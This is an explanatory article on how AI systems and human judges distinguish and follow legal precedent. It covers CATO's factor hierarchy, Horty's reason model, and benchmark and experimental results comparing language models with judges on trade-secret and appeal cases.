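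Editors at Shepard's and KeyCite have to work out from a published opinion which earlier decisions a court has rejected and on which points, and they often get this wrong. A company can instead require its appeals panel to record both in dedicated fields as part of its decision. A model could then search for related decisions the panel overlooked, and a reviewer could confirm each one before the flag takes effect.

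## Can models tell when a precedent does not fit?

A citator can show that a precedent is still valid, but a valid precedent may not fit the new case. Judges avoid following such precedents by distinguishing them. Much of the research on how a computer might do this uses CATO, a program that Vincent Aleven developed in the 1990s to teach students to argue from cases. CATO describes American trade-secret disputes with 26 factors, 13 favouring each side.

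### Arguing that a difference matters

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) compares a precedent with a new case. In both, a company sues a rival for stealing a secret.

| | Precedent | New case |
|---|---|---|
| For the plaintiff | It took security measures, and the rival deceived it | It took security measures, and the rival bribed its employee |
| For the defendant | The plaintiff told outsiders, and the information was available elsewhere | The plaintiff told outsiders, and anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart |
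| Winner | Plaintiff | Undecided |

CATO builds an argument in three steps. First, the plaintiff cites the precedent because both companies protected their secret and told outsiders about it.

The defendant then distinguishes the precedent. Only two kinds of difference count: a fact that helped the precedent's winner but is missing from the new case, and a new fact that helps the other side. The defendant can point out that nobody deceived the plaintiff this time and that the product reveals the secret. The bribery is also new, but it strengthens the plaintiff's case.

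The defendant may also cite a counterexample, a case that went the other way and is at least as similar. In Bench-Capon's counterexample, a company lost despite a bribe. The company had taken no security measures, so the plaintiff can distinguish that case in turn.

In the third step, the plaintiff *downplays* the differences by arguing that another fact replaces or cancels them. Bribery can replace the missing deception, because both are dishonest ways to get a secret. Similarly, the plaintiff can compare the ease of taking the product apart to a weakness in the precedent, where the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff still won. The plaintiff could also argue that the bribery cancels this weakness. Bench-Capon finds that reply less convincing, because bribery is about how the rival got the information, while the ease of taking the product apart is about whether there was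 a secret to steal.

### The factor hierarchy

CATO uses a *factor hierarchy* to decide which of these replies are available. The factors are at the bottom, broader concerns are above them, and the legal issues are at the top. This is a simplified part of it:

| Issue | Concern | Factors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information a trade secret? | Did the plaintiff protect it? | Security measures, telling outsiders |
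| Was the information a trade secret? | Could others get it without the plaintiff? | Available elsewhere, easy to learn from the product |
| Did the rival take it wrongfully? | Did the rival use dishonest means? | Deception, bribery |

One factor can replace or cancel another only if both lead up to the same concern or issue. The reply is more persuasive when they meet at a lower level. Deception and bribery meet at the first level above them, so bribery is a good replacement for deception.

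The hierarchy also lets a court ignore differences on points that nobody disputes. If the rival admits using dishonest means, it doesn't matter whether those means were deception or bribery.

Researchers disagree about whether the hierarchy should determine outcomes as well as organise arguments. Canavotto and Horty showed that precedent forces some outcomes only when the hierarchy is used, and others only when it is left out. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, argues that the broader concerns should help explain a decision but never force one.

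### How Horty's reason model limits distinguishing

No two cases are identical, so if any difference were enough to set a precedent aside, judges would never have to follow one. Horty's *reason model* prevents this by requiring judges to respect how earlier courts ranked the reasons on each side. Unlike the result model, it uses the reason a court gave for its decision, which may include only some of the factors that favoured the winner.

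Let R be the reason the court gave in a precedent, and L the set of factors that favoured the loser. The precedent ranks a reason V above an opposing reason U if

U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V.

The court's reason outweighs every combination of the loser's factors, and adding more factors for the winner can't weaken it. A library is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. A court may distinguish a precedent if adding its own decision and reason to the library leaves the library consistent.

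Suppose the court in the precedent said that the security measures were enough for the plaintiff to win. By saying so, it ranked security measures above telling outsiders, above availability elsewhere, and above the two combined. The table shows when a later court may rule for the defendant.

| Facts of the new case | Reason for ruling for the defendant | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, bribery, told outsiders, easy to learn from the product | The plaintiff told outsiders | No, because security measures outweigh this |
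| The same facts | The secret is easy to learn from the product | Yes, because the earlier court did not weigh this |
| Security measures, bribery, told outsiders | The plaintiff told outsiders | No, and the defendant has no other factor |

The absence of deception doesn't help the defendant in any of these rulings, because the earlier court did not rely on deception. If that court had given deception as its reason, the precedent would not apply to a bribery case, and the later court would not need to distinguish it.

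Distinguishing also has consequences for later cases. If the court rules for the defendant because the product gives the secret away, it ranks that fact above security measures and bribery. The next plaintiff with security measures and a similar product must then lose, unless another factor, such as deception, is in the plaintiff's favour. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons this way, rather than making and changing rules. *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) had argued that the usual view of rules is hard to reconcile with distinguishing.

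Other precedents can narrow the options further. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama court considered whether the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade was a trade secret. The defendants argued that others could easily copy it, but the court said this did not settle the matter. Bench-Capon reads the decision as ranking security measures above the ease of working out a secret. If *Mason* is in the library, the court in the bribery case can no longer rule for the defendant solely because the secret was easy to work out. It could still rule that telling outsiders and the ease of working out the secret together outweigh the security measures, because neither precedent weighed that combination.

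The reason model therefore limits distinguishing without preventing it. A judge can't reuse a reason that has already lost or rely on a detail that isn't a recognised factor, such as the furniture in a tenant's flat. But the model doesn't test how important a new factor is, and complicated cases often contain one. It also needs a record of the reason for each decision, which Chen and Zhang's "doesn't apply" label doesn't provide.

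A court can also avoid a precedent by changing its recorded reason. It might claim that the first plaintiff won only because of the security measures *and* the deception, so the precedent no longer covers bribery. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) proves that if courts may do this freely, the reason model collapses into the result model and the stated reasons no longer bind anyone. Mullins would treat such a change as a limited form of overruling. A company could follow this approach by letting any reviewer distinguish a case but only its appeals panel rewrite the stored reason.

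### A test with three levels of difficulty

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, first released in October 2025, tested whether language models can argue in CATO's way. Software generated pairs of cases with four factors each, and a second program calculated the right answers. Each of the three tasks had 253 pairs:

1. List every distinction between the two cases.
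2. Judge whether one given distinction can be emphasised or downplayed, using the hierarchy.
3. Find all the *significant* distinctions, meaning those that can be emphasised and can't be downplayed.

A distinction can be emphasised if the other case has nothing that supports the same concern for the same side, and downplayed if it does have such support. A factor may lead to several concerns, so the same distinction can be both emphasised and downplayed. Some links in the hierarchy are weak, and an opposing factor with a strong link to the same concern blocks their support.

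If every link in the simplified hierarchy above were strong, neither distinction in the bribery case would be significant. Bribery would stand in for deception, and the precedent had a weakness comparable to the product's giving the secret away. The reason model would still let the court rule for the defendant because of what the product reveals. The test therefore measures whether AI models can apply CATO's standard, which is not the only reasonable one.

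| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

Every model could list the differences, including the one that did not reason before answering, but the models began to fail when they had to judge which differences mattered.

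The scores on the third task understate how well the models judged individual distinctions, because an answer earned credit only if the whole list was right. The one pair of cases that Zhang and colleagues discuss as an example had four distinctions. Qwen3 with reasoning was right 79 percent of the time on the second task. At that rate it would get all four distinctions right about 38 percent of the time, which is close to its actual score of 34 percent. By the same calculation GPT-5 would score about 72 percent, far above its actual 23 percent. Accumulated small errors may therefore explain most of Qwen3's drop but not GPT-5's. The cases in the third task may also have been harder, since the software generated separate cases for each task.

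In that example, gpt-oss-120b correctly listed all four distinctions. One was that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, a fact missing from the precedent. The model called this distinction significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same issue. But it had missed one path through the hierarchy. The defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported that issue.

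Qwen3 worked through the same example more slowly and repeated the definitions several times. It correctly rejected another difference between the cases. The plaintiff in the precedent had revealed its secret in a public forum, and the plaintiff in the new case had revealed its secret during negotiations, which raised the same concern about secrecy.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues also counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the models produced while reasoning. They report that models consistently reasoned for longer when they got an answer wrong, but their own figures show an exception.

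| Model | Judging one distinction: right / wrong | Finding all significant ones: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 / 4,456 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 / 2,951 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9,246 / 10,872 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 / 1,865 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 / 5,250 | 15,263 / 15,290 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly less when it was wrong, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was tiny. GPT-5 had the largest gap, using 45 percent more tokens for wrong answers than for correct ones on the second task.

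Harder cases probably lead to both more reasoning and more errors, so these figures don't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Reasoning clearly helped Qwen3, which scored 79 percent on the second task with it and 30 percent without it. But a company can't treat a long explanation as a sign that the model has distinguished a case correctly.

### Do models represent the factors internally?

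The models in this test received the factors as a list, but with an ordinary case, a model would first have to recognise them in the text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for signs of this recognition inside three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Zhang and Ashley used a language model to write passages of two to four sentences, most of which illustrated one CATO factor. One described a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, to illustrate a lack of security measures. As each of the three models processed a passage, Zhang and Ashley recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a factor was present.

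The probes ranked passages with a factor above passages without it almost perfectly, for all 26 factors in all three models. They scored at least 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second method broke the activations into thousands of features, and five features per factor were enough for an average score of about 0.99.

However, a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words also did almost perfectly. The activations may therefore reflect a factor's typical wording rather than the legal idea behind it. To separate the two, Zhang and Ashley propose using passages with similar wording but different facts, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

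In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single sign both that a rival *could* have worked out the secret from the product and that it actually did. This overlap could cause mistakes, because these are different factors and a judge may need to distinguish a precedent on that point. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models confuse the two factors, or whether they use any of these features when they answer a question. Even a model that recognises every factor could fail at the next step, as the three-task test showed.

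### Applied and distinguished precedents

*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) examined whether programs that predict court decisions treat distinguished precedents as judges do. Valvoda and Cotterell trained several programs on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, then estimated how much each past case had influenced each prediction by calculating how the program's error would change if that case counted slightly more in training.

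They compared these influences with the precedents for each case. A precedent counted as *applied* if it had the same outcome as the new case, and as *distinguished* if it had a different one. The highest correlation was 0.18 for applied precedents and 0.02 for distinguished ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. For one type of program, the correlations with distinguished precedents were all slightly negative.

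The gap is less informative than it seems, because the figure of 0.18 includes every earlier case about the same legal claims, whether or not the judge cited it. For the cases that judges did cite, no correlation was above 0.013, so the programs hardly reflected the judges' choice of precedents of either kind. More accurate programs did not match the judges better. The most accurate had an overall correlation of 0.085, compared with 0.137 for the least accurate.

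Valvoda and Cotterell used BERT and LEGAL-BERT, small models that could not look up a precedent or explain a decision, so their result is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a system uses precedent properly.

### From coded cases to ordinary text

Scores on coded trade-secret cases could overstate or understate how well models handle ordinary cases. Ordinary text makes the first step harder, because a model has to find the relevant facts among many others. But few real decisions require tracing every path through a diagram or finding a complete list with no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may also appear to reason well about familiar areas of law by adapting arguments they have already seen.

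The models in the three-task test date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since come out. Models are likely to have improved most on tasks like this, puzzles with explicit rules, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. Two later tests used ordinary text, though neither repeated the three tasks.

*Validate Your Authority* tested models on 239 real court citations. GPT-5-mini found 83 percent of the cases in which a court had distinguished a precedent, and it was right 95 percent of the time when it gave that answer. Recognizing that a court has distinguished a precedent is easier than deciding whether to distinguish one, because the court has already identified the difference and explained why it matters. One of the tested models, probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly concluded that a later court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only corrected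 a party's overly broad reading of it.

The second test comes closer to the decision a retrieval-guided judge has to make. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash past cases that a careful judge would usually distinguish from the new request. Each was a near-copy of a borderline request, with one to five details changed so that it deserved denial. In one new request, a customer who had played a game for three hours wanted a refund because an update had removed an advertised feature. One copy concerned in-game currency that the policy excluded, another a banned account, and the third a purchase made 200 days earlier. None of these grounds for denial applied to the new request.

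The model approved 59 percent of the new requests when the past decisions were hidden, and 29 percent when each past case was shown with its correct decision, "deny". Some of the policies left room for discretion, so a past denial may sometimes have been useful guidance. But in many cases the model apparently counted a past denial against a new request when it should not have, because the reason for the denial was absent from the new request.

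The model also seemed to notice differences without judging their importance. When the past decisions were hidden, cases that deserved approval made the model stricter than cases that deserved denial. If it had been responding to differences that mattered, this effect should have appeared mainly on requests that people would deny. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests. The effect was about 25 points on requests the judges favoured approving and 23 on those they favoured denying.

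One possible explanation is that the model counts any fact missing from a request against it, whether or not the policy makes that fact decisive. Another is that strong past cases raise the standard. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with an overall effect of 21 points, so the problem is not limited to one model.

Reasoning before answering reduced the influence of past decisions but did not remove it. In a separate test with invented policies, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 55 points without reasoning and by 38 points with it.

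A company with a small, stable set of factors doesn't have to leave the whole judgement to a model. In the three-task test, ordinary software worked out every correct answer from the factors and the hierarchy. A model could identify the factors in each request, a person could check them, and software could make the comparison. Someone would still have to decide which facts count as factors and how they relate, and update the list as new kinds of request arrive.

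## AI models as appeal judges: following precedent more closely than human judges

Trade-secret puzzles give a model a list of factors, whereas judges work from briefs, a statute and the text of earlier decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal with these materials. They took the case from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, in which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had given it to 31 US federal judges.

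### One legal question, two defendants and two precedents

The case is fictional but closely resembles a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army. He arranged ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

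The appeal depends on whether aiding and abetting requires help that is "specifically directed" at the crimes. The tribunal's statute doesn't define the offence. Both sides agree that the general's help was not specifically directed, so he goes free if the law requires specific direction; otherwise his conviction stands.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant, whose character had no bearing on the legal question. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

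They also varied the precedent. Each judge received one earlier decision by the same appeals court:

| Precedent | What it states | Outcome it supports | Reason not to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Šainović* | Specific direction is not required | Conviction | The earlier defendant helped members of his own army and was at the scene, and a dissenting judge thought the court had no need to decide the point |
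| *Vasiljević* | An aider's acts are "specifically directed" at a crime | Acquittal | The court described aiding and abetting only to contrast it with another offence |

A *dictum* is a remark that a court didn't need for its decision, and it doesn't bind later courts. Spamann describes both precedents as "dicta or distinguishable" in the study's *Online Appendix*. A judge could therefore reasonably follow either one or decline to. In each version, the side that the precedent hurt explained in its brief why the court should not follow it.

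*Vasiljević* looks like the weaker precedent. The court in *Šainović* reviewed the case law at length before it rejected the requirement, while the passage from *Vasiljević* comes from a discussion of something else. But one judge argued that the *Vasiljević* court applied its definition to the facts, which would make the definition more than a passing remark.

### How the judges decided

The *Online Appendix* lists every decision with the judge's reasons. It has 32 entries, one more than the published number of judges. These are the shares that affirmed the conviction:

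| Defendant | With *Šainović* (supports conviction) | With *Vasiljević* (supports acquittal) |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat, sympathetic | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Vuković, unsympathetic | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

Vuković lost 13 of 15 appeals and Horvat 7 of 17, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The precedent made almost no difference, as judges affirmed 61 percent of the time when it supported conviction and 64 percent when it supported acquittal. Their decisions agreed with the precedent in 16 of the 32 entries, the rate expected by chance. The law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

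The numbers are small. Three judges recorded a reversal but gave reasons for upholding the conviction, so they apparently entered the wrong decision. Correcting those entries narrows the gap between the defendants to about 40 points. Three judges also complained that the time they had, about 50 minutes, was too short.

The judges' written reasons were about law and policy. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Yet the defendant seems to have affected how the judges read the precedent. Of the judges who discussed *Šainović*, all five who had Vuković as the defendant followed it, compared with three of the six who had Horvat. One judge who declined to follow it noted that the earlier defendant had commanded the unit and been at the scene, whereas Horvat had only sent support from a distance. That is a respectable way to distinguish a precedent, but it applies equally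 to Vuković, and no judge used it for him.

A case library built from these decisions would contain contradictions that nobody could explain from the records, because the judges' reasons leave out the fact that best predicts the outcomes. One judge held that specific direction is an element of the offence and another held that it is not, though both applied the same law and had read the same precedent.

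### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o nearly the same task as the judges. One difference, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, is that the model received summaries of the earlier decisions, whereas the judges could open the full texts. A summary may make a precedent look clearer than it is.

The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had given the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools, who also responded to the law and not to sympathy. According to *Study*, by the technology news site Tech.co, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 percent of its decisions and the students in 85 percent of theirs.

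Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that this formalism, or strict adherence to legal rules, is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts on one model can't establish that. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tried the same two kinds of prompt in other cases, on GPT-4o and two more models. They found that the prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people.

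In Katz and Zamir's six experiments, which covered about 50,000 decisions, adding precedents had little effect on the models and a larger effect on the human participants. This is hard to reconcile with the result on precedent. Perhaps the legal rules supplied with their cases already settled the outcome for a model that applied the law. In the war-crimes appeal, the statute left the key question open, and the precedent was the most direct answer available. Yao and colleagues' finding that past decisions matter mostly in close calls fits this explanation, which nobody has tested.

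### A car accident under a rule and a standard

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute about a car accident. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, and the answer depends on where the court sits. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had already tested 61 federal judges on the same dispute for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*.

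Courts in Wyoming use a *rule*, which settles the answer once the facts are known. They apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota use a *standard*, which requires judgement. They apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
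|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, making eight versions in all. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so in 52 percent of their decisions. The fullest public summary, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, adds that the judges were always correct in two versions, both set in Wyoming. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, although that difference could be due to chance. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or GPT-5.

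Comparing the rule with the standard tests whether GPT-5 is consistent only when the law leaves it no choice. It was just as consistent under the standard. That could mean that GPT-5 found the best answer to a loosely worded test each time, or that it treated the standard as a rule. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Klerman and Spamann assumed which answer is "correct" in South Dakota. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge who applied the law of the accident state there may have been using the discretion a standard is meant to give.

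The design also has a flaw, which Klerman and Spamann concede. The rule in the Wyoming cases always required the law of the accident state, and the standard in the South Dakota cases always favored the law of the parties' home state. A judge who preferred the law of the accident state would be right in every Wyoming case, wrong in every South Dakota case, and score about 50 percent overall. The judges' weaker results in South Dakota might therefore reflect which state's law the standard favored rather than how loosely it was worded.

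Strict adherence is not something all language models share. Computertrends lists the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tested:

| Model | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The two lowest-scoring models did no better than the judges. Their overall score of 50 percent could mean that they guessed, or that they favoured one kind of answer whichever court they were in.

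### Is the formalist the better judge?

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad decision. Their main argument is that GPT-4o resembled the students, whom few people would call qualified to be judges. Experienced judges decided differently, so experience may teach something that the students and the model lack. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

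Posner also suggests that models become formalist because they are trained on judicial opinions, which give an "official story" in which judges apply only the law. A model learns this story but has no access to the motives behind the decisions. If that is right, training on more opinions would make models more formalist.

The obvious reply is that the judges in the first experiment were swayed by facts that should not have counted. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy "bias" in their 2024 paper. Whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction is a general question, so the answer must be the same for a repentant Croat as for an unrepentant Serb. Remorse might justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal concerned only guilt. Because the judges didn't give sympathy as a reason, no higher court could review it and no later judge could apply it consistently.

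The car-accident experiment makes it even harder to credit the judges with wisdom. They departed from the law in nearly half of their decisions, but did not favour the sympathetic party. Some may have preferred one state's law on policy grounds, but the results don't suggest that they were trying to do justice between the two people in front of them.

The weakness of the precedent in the war-crimes case probably doesn't explain much of why the judges ignored it. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 299 judges in seven countries and gave some of them a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable.

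Posner and Saran's experiments don't show that formalism is the better policy for a machine, because neither includes a case in which the law clearly leads to an injustice. They therefore don't test whether judges or models know when to depart from the law. Katz and Zamir studied the tension between law and justice directly. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. This is better evidence that models are rigid than anything in the war-crimes appeal. A company that wants its assistant to make exceptions would be wise to write them into the policy or have the assistant pass such cases to a person.

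When a case could go either way, Posner would rather have a person decide it, so that others can argue about the decision. This preference doesn't depend on accuracy.

### Would the models follow a bad precedent?

A model that follows precedent more than 90 percent of the time might be a careful judge, or it might follow whatever it is given. These experiments don't show which, because they never include a precedent that a careful judge would have to reject. *Šainović* and *Vasiljević* came from the right court, addressed the right question, had not been overruled and, in the experiment, were newer than the trial judgment. GPT-5 likewise worked with doctrines that were in force. Models in other tests did rely on expired documents and on past denials that didn't fit the new request, so it is reasonable to worry that a model would follow a precedent it should reject, but the results on these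 two cases don't show that it would.

There is one hint that GPT-4o followed precedent indiscriminately. If Tech.co's figure is right and the model saw the two precedents equally often, it must have followed each of them, including *Vasiljević*, more than 80 percent of the time. Seven of the nine judges who discussed *Vasiljević* declined to follow it, and several of them called the passage dictum or said that the defence had taken it out of context. The model apparently gave that passage much more weight than they did. Still, following it was permissible, and the judges' scepticism may be partly due to the defendant, who was Vuković for six of the nine.

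The same case would make a good test of conflicting precedents if a model received both decisions at once. Spamann and Klöhn dated both 23 January 2014, so the decisions tie under the ranking rule of Di Florio and colleagues. IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting*, a page from the tribunal's successor body, shows that a judgment of July 2004 already quotes *Vasiljević*. With the real dates, the rule would select *Šainović* because it is about ten years newer.

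The real *Šainović* court faced a conflict among its own earlier decisions about specific direction, with *Perišić* on one side and two other judgments on the other. According to IRMCT's *Specific direction*, the court said it had to choose which line to follow, or depart from both if it had cogent reasons.

Researchers could test for blind adherence by adding just one more version of the appeal, in which the model receives *Vasiljević* with a notice that a later decision has overruled it. If the model acquitted as often with the notice as without it, it would be following the precedent despite the notice.
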